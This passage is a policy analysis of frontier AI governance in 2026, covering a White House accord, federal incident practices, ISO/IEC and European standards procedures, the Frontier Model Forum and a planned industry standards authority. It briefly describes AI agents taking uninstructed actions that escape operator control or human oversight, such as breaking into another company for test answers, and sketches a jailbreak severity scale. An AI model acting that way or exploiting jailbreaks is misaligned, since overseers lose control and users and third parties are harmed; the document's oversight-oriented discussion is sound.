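Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions open. The signatories promised to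 meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. The accord therefore leaves the companies to write the standards, although the government already has a centre that could do so.

### The October incident practices

On 16 October 2026 the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The document is a good example of how NIST turns a policy goal into guidance others can use. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for government and industry to include AI in their incident response plans. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented that instruction at a May 2026 NIST workshop, to which NIST had invited developers, incident responders, infrastructure operators, academics and officials. Members of the consortium's task group on agents gave feedback between the workshop and publication.

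The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, from The Vanguard USA, gives the definition as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls on the scope of the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

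"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. Under this definition, it is not a control incident if an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid on a web page. It probably is a control incident if an agent working on a security exercise breaks into another company to look for the answers.

The definition doesn't require harm, so it would probably cover the case where OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, which the EU's reporting deadlines may miss. Other governments could therefore borrow the term. British ministers might use it when deciding what counts as a "loss of oversight or control" under their proposed law.

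The document groups the practices into five phases:

1. **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, and rehearse the response to an incident.
2. **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
3. **Respond:** stop the agents and preserve the evidence.
4. **Recover:** confirm that the agents are contained before restarting them.
5. **Report:** inform the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

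Organisations should first meet any legal duty to report, such as telling CISA about a cybersecurity incident. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the centre and the NSA. An organisation should start or resume a training run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. As under the EU's Code, the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

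The practices are voluntary, and no agency checks whether companies follow them. But the practices recommend using independent external auditors, which the accord's signatories have already promised to do. Those auditors could check companies against the practices, which would add some of the detail the accord lacks.

Courts and insurers could also give the document some force. A lawyer who belongs to NIST's consortium predicts in the National Law Review that it will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Someone who sued a developer after an incident could ask why it had ignored advice from three federal agencies, and insurers or customers could put the definitions into questionnaires and contracts. No court is obliged to accept the benchmark, but this is a plausible way for a voluntary text to gain influence without a new law.

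### Who controls the centre

The centre still publishes guidance but no longer publishes its evaluations of models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also made it remove the notice of its new work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The order's 60-day deadline passed in August, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research.

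The centre's silence about its tests weakens any standard based on them. If the centre found that a model could take over a company network, a foreign institute could not repeat the test to check the result, buyers could not compare the model with its rivals, and independent researchers could not point out mistakes.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left too. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

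Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a change while the evaluations remain unpublished.

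The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. With that budget, it would struggle to test every major developer's models while also helping to write guidance. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on money Congress had already approved.

The administration has cited coordination as its reason. In June a White House spokeswoman told reporters that many agencies were carrying out Trump's AI policy and working closely together. In October a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. This is reasonable, since the executive order spread the work over several agencies. It may explain the move, but not why the centre can't publish the parts of its evaluations that are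 safe to release. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

It pointed instead to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to his new Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced this task force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the federal personnel office. None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

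The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the force will also review how organisations report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Counting from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. It could make the October practices the basis of federal incident reporting, or give that work to the security agencies.

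### Whether staying voluntary wins acceptance

Developers may be more open with the centre because it doesn't regulate them. Five large companies agreed to let it test their models, though no law required them to. When security officials took over part of its work, OpenAI defended the centre in talks with the administration, and later asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for a stronger regulator, so this suggests OpenAI values the centre's work, or at least prefers it to NSA review.

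However, it is easy for companies to agree to work with the centre, because it cannot delay a release and they can end their cooperation if a test goes badly. OpenAI's support shows that developers will accept a voluntary tester, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a strict threshold from the same body.

Voluntary review also loses its main advantage if companies think a bad result will lead to government pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. If he is right, companies face much of the burden of regulation without public rules they could follow or challenge, and so would have reason to show the testers less.

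The US government sometimes has one agency both test products and regulate them. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Cars are much easier to test, because the agency can buy one and crash it in a known way, while AI testers depend on the developer for early access to a new model and for knowledge about it. Voluntary cooperation makes sense while the test methods are still developing, but it is less convincing as a permanent way to decide whether a developer may release a dangerous model.

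### What the new Congress could change

Fortune reported that Democrats swept the November 2026 midterm elections. If they control the committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027, they could start by calling the responsible officials to testify and demanding to see the August framework, neither of which requires Trump's signature. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing.

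Congress could also give the centre more security in law, with its own budget, fixed terms for its director and a duty to publish results that aren't classified. It could go further and require tests before release. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that the public can question. The six companies that signed the accord have accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it harder to oppose a law based on the same four layers.

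Trump could veto any of these laws, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", so a law that made testing compulsory would probably fail without many Republican votes. More money for the centre has a better chance, because the president and Congress have to agree on spending every year. Lawmakers could attach to that funding a requirement that the centre publish its evaluations.

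## How ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies write a standard

NIST and the UK institute can work out how to test a model, but only a vote of the national standards bodies that belong to ISO and IEC can make their method an international standard. ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a shared committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. A separate European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes the standards that can bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

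### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) explain the procedure in Part 1 of their Directives, which apply to all their committees. SC 42's parent committee also has its own procedures, set out in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), so some details may differ for AI standards.

If Britain wanted an international standard for testing whether a model can take over a simulated company network, the British standards body could propose it to SC 42. The UK institute or a single developer could not, because only national bodies, other committees, ISO and IEC officials, and organisations with category A liaison status can make proposals. Liaison organisations in this category must be non-profit and have members worldwide or across a broad region. They can comment on drafts and appoint experts, but they cannot vote.

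The proposer supplies a first draft, or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. The committee's active member countries, known as P-members, then vote on whether to begin. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of the countries in favour must also promise to provide experts.

A working group of these experts writes the text. For the cyber test, they would have to agree on how many attempts a model gets, how many tokens it may use and how testers report the result. Experts appointed by a country act in a personal capacity, so a British expert doesn't speak for Britain.

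When the drafting group agrees on a text, the national bodies comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment, and its chair decides whether there is consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. If an important group keeps opposing a substantial point, the chair must try to resolve the disagreement, but the opposing group has no veto. The draft then goes to the national bodies for an enquiry vote and usually a final vote.

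| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote again | 6 weeks |
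| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

The votes and the shortest normal comment period add up to 38 weeks, not counting time spent writing or revising. The committee's secretariat may take up to 16 weeks to prepare the text for the enquiry and another 16 to prepare the final draft. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached its final vote within 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

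### Why 73% in favour may not be enough

For an enquiry draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The same conditions apply to the final draft.

Suppose 30 P-members and no other countries vote on the cyber test, with 22 in favour and 8 against. More than two-thirds of the votes (73%) are in favour, but the draft fails because 26.7% are against. If one opponent changed sides, the draft would pass 23 to 7, with 23.3% against.

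So when only P-members vote, a draft in effect needs three-quarters of the votes. Other countries can change the result, because P-members must vote on an enquiry draft but all full members of ISO may, according to ISO's guide to voting. If two other countries joined the 22 in favour, the 8 negative votes would be exactly a quarter of the 32 cast, and the draft would pass.

Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical comments. If one of the eight opponents gave no technical reason, the count would be 22 to 7 and the draft would pass with 24.1% against. A government that dislikes a standard for political reasons therefore has to offer a technical objection for its negative vote to count.

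If the enquiry vote fails, the committee can revise the draft and hold an eight-week vote, ask for more comments, turn the draft into a less formal document, or drop the project. If the vote succeeds and the text needs no technical changes, the committee can skip the final vote.

### What the existing standards require

SC 42 has produced two standards that matter to developers. According to allAfrica, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management.

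A management system here means the way an organisation runs its AI work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign clear responsibilities and assess the risks and effects of its AI systems. It must then choose controls, audit its own work and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier can check all this and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on how to identify, analyse and reduce AI risks. Because it sets no requirements, a company can't be certified against it.

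ISO/IEC Guide 51 is for committees that include safety provisions in their standards. It treats safety as freedom from intolerable risk, but doesn't determine how much risk from AI is tolerable. A committee that follows the guide considers how people will use a product and how they might foreseeably misuse it, then identifies the hazards and works out how to reduce them. Changes to the product itself come first, protective devices second and warnings last. An AI developer following this order might first leave dangerous biological data out of the training material, then add a filter, and only then rely on a warning in the terms of service.

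A certificate under 42001 does not show that a model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Suppose a certified developer's procedures require a cyber test before every release and let the chief executive make the final decision. The model takes over a practice network in eight of ten attempts, and the chief executive accepts this result and releases the model. An auditor could find that the company ran the test, kept the records and made the decision as its procedures required, and the certificate would remain valid.

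The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody is responsible for each risk and that records exist, both of which the AI Office also has to check. Certifying the model itself would be much harder, since the UK institute has warned that current evaluations can't give confident assurance of safety. The Eswatini Standards Authority met a similar difficulty when it helped launch a centre for AI safety and standards in October 2026. According to allAfrica, the centre will explore certification, but first it needs validated assessment methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

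ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 apply to AI in general, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* found in 2026 that frontier AI still lacked relevant standards. SC 42 may have early work relevant to frontier models, but developers have no finished international standard for testing dangerous abilities. If the committee registered such a project in December 2026, it would have until December 2029 to reach a final vote under the 36-month limit.

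### The European route

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, write European standards through national bodies, much as ISO and IEC do. The main difference is that the European Commission is involved before drafting and after publication. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission formally requests a standard, which then goes through drafting, an enquiry, a formal vote and publication. The Commission then assesses the published standard, which brings a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

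The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman. The Commission wanted standards that would help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee, had to write rules for many kinds of high-risk AI system, from hiring software to tools for the police.

JTC 21 missed its first deadline of April 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states, projected delivery in the second half of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. JTC 21 also couldn't simply copy international standards, because they didn't cover some of what the AI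 Act requires.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard that passed its enquiry could be published without a formal vote, and a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

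CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary and that every national member could still take part in the enquiry. But when a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A company could therefore follow a standard with a fault that experts had already pointed out. This may be acceptable for rules on record-keeping, which are fairly easy to correct later, but it would be riskier for a test that determines whether a developer may release a dangerous model.

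EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. It helps providers of high-risk systems show that they meet Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. It took almost 41 months to get from request to citation. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping are meant to complete the set.

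By then the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in writing the standards, in setting up national authorities and in arranging how to check whether systems comply.

### Standards for general-purpose models

EN 18286 does not cover the duties of frontier developers under Article 55. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which updated the original request, also concerns high-risk systems. A standard for frontier models would therefore need its own request.

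Article 40 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). These requests must cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. They must cover general-purpose models "as applicable", which seems to give the Commission more room to decide when to ask.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was delaying work on standards for AI models so that it could first test the Code of Practice. He wrote that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The timetable of EN 18286 supports his estimate. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and JTC 21 and the Commission needed 41 months, as they did for EN 18286, the citation would come in June 2030.

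The Commission could ask for standards in parts. It has good reasons not to ask for everything now, because officials are only beginning to see which parts of the Code work, and a standard written in 2025 would probably have contained cyber tests that models passed within a year. But if it waited for the whole science to mature, it would be relying on a Code that companies can decline to sign, unless it used one of its legal alternatives. JTC 21 could start with the format of risk reports, the records a developer keeps and the responsibilities of its staff, since it has just finished a similar standard for high-risk systems. The Commission could request tests of dangerous abilities once the institutes agree on more of the methods.

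### Slowness and the faster formats

The 36 months a committee has to write a standard is a long time in frontier AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. The delay does less harm to the parts of a test that change slowly, such as the rules for reporting results.

ISO and IEC also have faster formats. To meet particular market needs, a committee may publish a draft agreed by a working group as a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification, without the enquiry and final vote of a full standard. If technical questions hold up a full standard, the committee can also publish a Technical Specification while it keeps working towards agreement. The cyber test's reporting rules could therefore come out as a specification first, and evaluators could try them before SC 42 proposed a full standard.

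A specification has less authority because fewer countries have had the chance to examine and vote on it. It also gives no presumption of conformity in the EU, which comes only from harmonised European standards or the Commission's own common specifications. But less authority may be an advantage for a method that will need correcting after a year.

Under another rule, time that laboratories spend trying out a method together doesn't count towards a project's development time. Several institutes could therefore run the draft cyber test on the same model, find out why their scores differed and correct the text without risking automatic cancellation. This would delay the standard but make it more likely to work.

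### Who writes the text

SC 42 needs people who have tested frontier models, and most of them work for a few developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators. If only a few countries have the expertise for a project, the Directives allow the committee to ask to start with fewer than the usual five countries. The head of a working group may also invite a guest to up to two meetings. A member of the UK institute could attend as a guest to explain its simulated attack, but would need a formal appointment to help write the standard.

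ISO sends each enquiry draft to all its members, who show it to as many interested people in their own countries as possible. Even the best experts therefore can't contribute classified tasks or working instructions for getting round a model's safeguards.

The expertise of company staff also gives their employers influence. This matters because committees make choices about values as well as technology. The European Ombudsman notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people's safety and fundamental rights need. For example, a committee writing a test for hiring software might have to decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, and an engineer whose employer sells the software has a stake in that decision.

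A complainant to the European Ombudsman questioned whether the Commission was doing enough to make the standards bodies' work transparent, inclusive and accountable. It was concerned about the range of experts on JTC 21 and the rules on transparency. The Commission answered its written questions and met its representatives in January 2025.

Some parts of the process limit company influence. National bodies cast the votes, so a company with experts in a working group has to persuade those bodies as well as the other experts. Consumer groups can also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. This example doesn't show that such groups have as many people involved as companies do.

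Under the ISO/IEC procedure, nobody can make technical changes to the final draft, and the committee keeps any late comments for the next revision. An organisation that wants real influence therefore needs someone in the working group while the experts are still writing, years before the standard is published.

A small organisation that lent one expert to a committee for a day a week over three years would give up about 150 working days. A large developer would hardly notice, but a university group or a charity might have to drop another project. The Directives encourage committees to work by correspondence and online, which saves travel but not time. Governments that want independent experts on SC 42 will probably have to pay for their time.

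Readers of the finished standard usually have to pay too. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a paid download. Sales help fund the standards bodies, and a frontier developer can easily afford the price. It is a greater obstacle for journalists, small companies and researchers who want to know what a certificate covers. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit groups access to four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, because of an overriding public interest in disclosure. The case for free publication would be at least as strong for a standard that determined how developers test for catastrophic risks.

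### Rivalry between states

China and the United States both belong to ISO and take part in SC 42. The network of government institutes includes the United States but not China, so the committee is one of the few places where experts from both countries could agree on a test method. But Fort saw American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as a serious obstacle to cooperation.

China and the United States each have one vote, which limits what either can do. In the example with 30 votes, either country would need seven allies to block a standard and many more to pass one. Chairs of working groups, project leaders and secretariats must also set aside their national positions.

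A determined country can still gain influence by proposing many projects, supplying good first drafts and sending many experts. Committees can cap the number of experts from each country in response. Other governments can also propose and staff their own projects, which would do more to balance China's influence than staying away.

Rivalry between China and the United States will probably make some kinds of standard harder to agree on than others. The two countries could agree on how to report the number of attempts in a cyber test without either revealing a secret. They would find it much harder to agree on the level of cyber ability at which a developer must hold back a model, because each might suspect the other of wanting to slow its industry. Even if a standard passed a vote, neither country would have to make it compulsory at home.

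### The Appia Foundation

Even a good standard may not tell an auditor exactly what evidence to ask for. A new industry body, the Appia Foundation, is supposed to fill in that detail. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the new body on 17 June 2026. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation. According to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*, its members also include Arm, Ericsson, Mastercard and Mitsubishi Electric.

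Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifications for AI* describes two layers of Appia specifications. The requirements and guidance layer will help companies understand what they have to do, and the assessment layer will help others check whether they have done it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems. An Appia specification might add that the risk assessment for a model that writes software must cover cyber-attacks, and that an assessor should see the complete records of at least ten test runs.

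Companies could then reuse the results. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* explains that customers can rely on a supplier's evidence that a component conforms, without repeating the work. A bank that built a customer service program on a frontier model could use the developer's evidence about the model and test only what it had added. This would save a lot of work, but only until the developer changed the model, and some risks would depend on how the bank used the model.

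Appia's criteria will also be only as demanding as the rules they are based on. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions translating international standards and "established frameworks" into assessment criteria. No international standard for frontier models is finished, so Appia might start from the companies' own safety frameworks. Outsiders could then check more easily whether OpenAI and Anthropic had each followed their own rules, but those rules would still differ.

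The companies that help write the criteria may later be assessed against them. The Linux Foundation promises neutral governance, but the arrangement would be more convincing if government institutes and independent evaluators had a say in the criteria for severe risks. Even a strict specification is of little use if a company can choose a lenient assessor.

Appia does not call its criteria standards, though it expects that some may become standards later. It belongs to the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which took SPDX, a format for listing a piece of software's components, through ISO and IEC's joint committee. SPDX became an international standard in 2021. An Appia specification for reporting cyber tests could follow the same path after auditors had used it for a year or two, so the national bodies would vote on a text already tried in practice.

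## The Frontier Model Forum and the developers' planned standards authority

The Appia Foundation wants to make it easier to check whether a company has followed existing rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest AI developers, works on the rules themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and it publishes advice on managing severe risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also want a stronger body, which they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

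### How the Forum works

The Forum is a non-profit association funded by its member companies. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. Only firms that build frontier models can become members, so the people who write the Forum's advice often know how the newest systems behave before outsiders do. Customers, campaigners and governments are not members, although the Forum invites comments on its reports.

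In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to privately share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, attempts to misuse AI models, and newly discovered dangerous abilities. If Anthropic found a jailbreak that made Claude give instructions for building a weapon, it could warn OpenAI and Google before someone tried the same prompt on their models. Such warnings are valuable because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. But outsiders can't tell how often members send them, or whether members withhold embarrassing ones.

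### Advice on capability assessments

In the introduction to a series of technical reports on company safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum says it wants developers to apply their frameworks more consistently, so that they know what counts as adequate practice and outsiders can compare companies' assurances. The Forum sees growing agreement on how to structure frameworks but significant variation in how companies implement them. It wants the series to inform people about current practice and support efforts to write standards.

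The first report covers capability assessments, the procedures for checking whether a model has abilities that could pose a significant risk. The Forum's outline of a framework follows the usual order, from naming risks and setting thresholds to testing the model and adding safeguards.

The outline also calls for several layers of protection. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will sometimes answer one, and monitoring may then catch the user. The developer should check that these layers work against sophisticated attackers. It should also have an internal structure that keeps the whole process running, including third-party assessments.

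Good advice on capability assessments can make a test result more trustworthy, but it leaves the most contested decisions to each company. Two members could run the same test, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release. The Forum planned separate reports on thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. Advice on capability assessments is still a reasonable place for an association of competitors to start.

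### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum has since moved from describing practice to proposing a measure that all developers could use. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the draft, which rates jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyber-attacks. Many companies already have their own ratings, so one company's security team may call a flaw severe while another's calls it moderate.

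The draft gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Two measure severity: how much ability the attacker gains, and how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. The other two measure how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The gain in ability matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating.

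A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score zero for gain, because criminals can already buy that service. It would score higher if the attack were much stronger than any they could buy. A jailbreak scores three for gain if the model can do about as much as it could with no safeguards. For the range of attacks, a jailbreak scores zero if it works for a single action or target, and three if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign.

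The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have at the time. The same jailbreak could score three in 2026 and zero in 2028 if freely available models had caught up. Scoring this way helps a security team decide which flaw to fix first, but someone who looked only at the scores might think jailbreaks were becoming less dangerous when attackers were becoming better equipped. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by always comparing with the models of 2023.

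The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. A finished scale would let companies describe the same flaw in the same words. Someone would still have to decide how quickly a developer must repair a critical flaw, and whether the developer should withdraw the model in the meantime.

### When a member ignores the advice

The Forum has no legal power over its members. If one of them released a model without a test the other members considered essential, they could complain in private and the Forum could publish clearer advice, but it could not fine the company, delay the release or recall the model.

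Expulsion is the harshest penalty an association can impose, but it would make little sense for the Forum. An expelled company would no longer receive its competitors' warnings about jailbreaks and attacks. Its models might then become more dangerous, harming users who had no part in the decision. The Forum would also lose the company's dues and any information the company had about new threats.

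These limits help explain why some of the founders want another organisation. But 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another body would solve the problem. The person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to answer public worry. A new authority would therefore need powers that the Forum lacks.

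### From Hassabis's proposal to a working group

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms.

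Hassabis thought most of the money would have to come from the industry. The body would need to pay salaries that attract the best researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. By mid-August he had discussed the proposal with the leaders of other AI laboratories, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and said the three companies were working on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. The talks were already under way by then, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

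At first the companies wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House reportedly told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

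They then decided to go ahead alone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the authority, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. This account of the stalled order, and almost everything known about the authority's design, comes from The Information's unnamed sources.

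### What the authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks from The Information's report:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and developers

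The last two would fill gaps in what the companies have already promised. The White House accord, for instance, leaves open who is qualified to audit its signatories. The authority could require auditors to have experience with frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. It could also define how much an auditor must see, so that a company couldn't meet its promise with a week-long review of its policy documents.

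The working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre had too few resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and wanted the authority to carry out additional evaluations. Their concern is reasonable, since the centre's budget is only $10 million a year, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could match by paying about $3.3 million each.

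Running tests would also help the authority write better standards, because its staff would discover which instructions don't work. But the authority might hire away some of the few people who could do the same job for the government. Developers might also come to prefer the tester they pay for. 李 reports that the companies had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

The developers also had not settled who would have to take part. The authority's first evaluations were not expected to cover models from Meta or many developers of open-weight models. The authority would write criteria for which models need an evaluation, and a developer left out at first could come under the standards later if its models became capable enough.

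### Who might lead it, and whether it exists

The sources named Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar as possible chief executives. Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Prabhakar ran the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor, were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US centre.

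The list shows that the working group was looking for people with influence in both parties and knowledge of testing. Nobody had yet formally approached some of the candidates, so the list isn't evidence that any of them wanted the job. Christiano has expertise but would also have a conflict of interest, because he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He would probably have to stay out of decisions about OpenAI, one of the companies the authority would most need to examine.

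Reports conflict on whether the authority has launched, but the companies' own statements show only that it is planned. OpenAI's September statement described work in progress. The Indian Express's *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* reports that Hassabis told a conference in Dublin on 14 October that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed. He may have meant something broader than the three-company project, but he was not describing an organisation that had already opened.

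The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were still asking for common standards at the end of November. In El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI's founders call for standards flexible enough to let companies use different methods, while Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough. The article does not report that either company announced the planned authority's launch, and the authority's name, candidates and timetable still come only from unnamed sources.

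### How FINRA gets its power

Like the planned authority, FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it oversees. Its power over those firms comes from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to most of them. FINRA must also submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that can reject them.

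| | FINRA | Planned authority, according to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it for nearly all brokers that serve the public | No legal requirement; the companies have not settled the terms |
| Rules | The SEC reviews them and can reject them | No government oversight planned at first |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm | The companies have not set out any powers |
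| If a firm is outside | It generally cannot deal with the public | It can keep releasing models |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | The companies have not described a procedure |
| Funding | Mostly fees from the firms it oversees | Hassabis proposed that industry provide most of it |

FINRA can fine a brokerage firm that misled its customers, and a firm that refuses to pay risks expulsion and the loss of its business. If the planned authority found that a developer had released a model without the agreed cyber test, the developer could reject the finding, resign, and still sell the model the next day. Its customers may trust it less, but some will care more about what the model can do.

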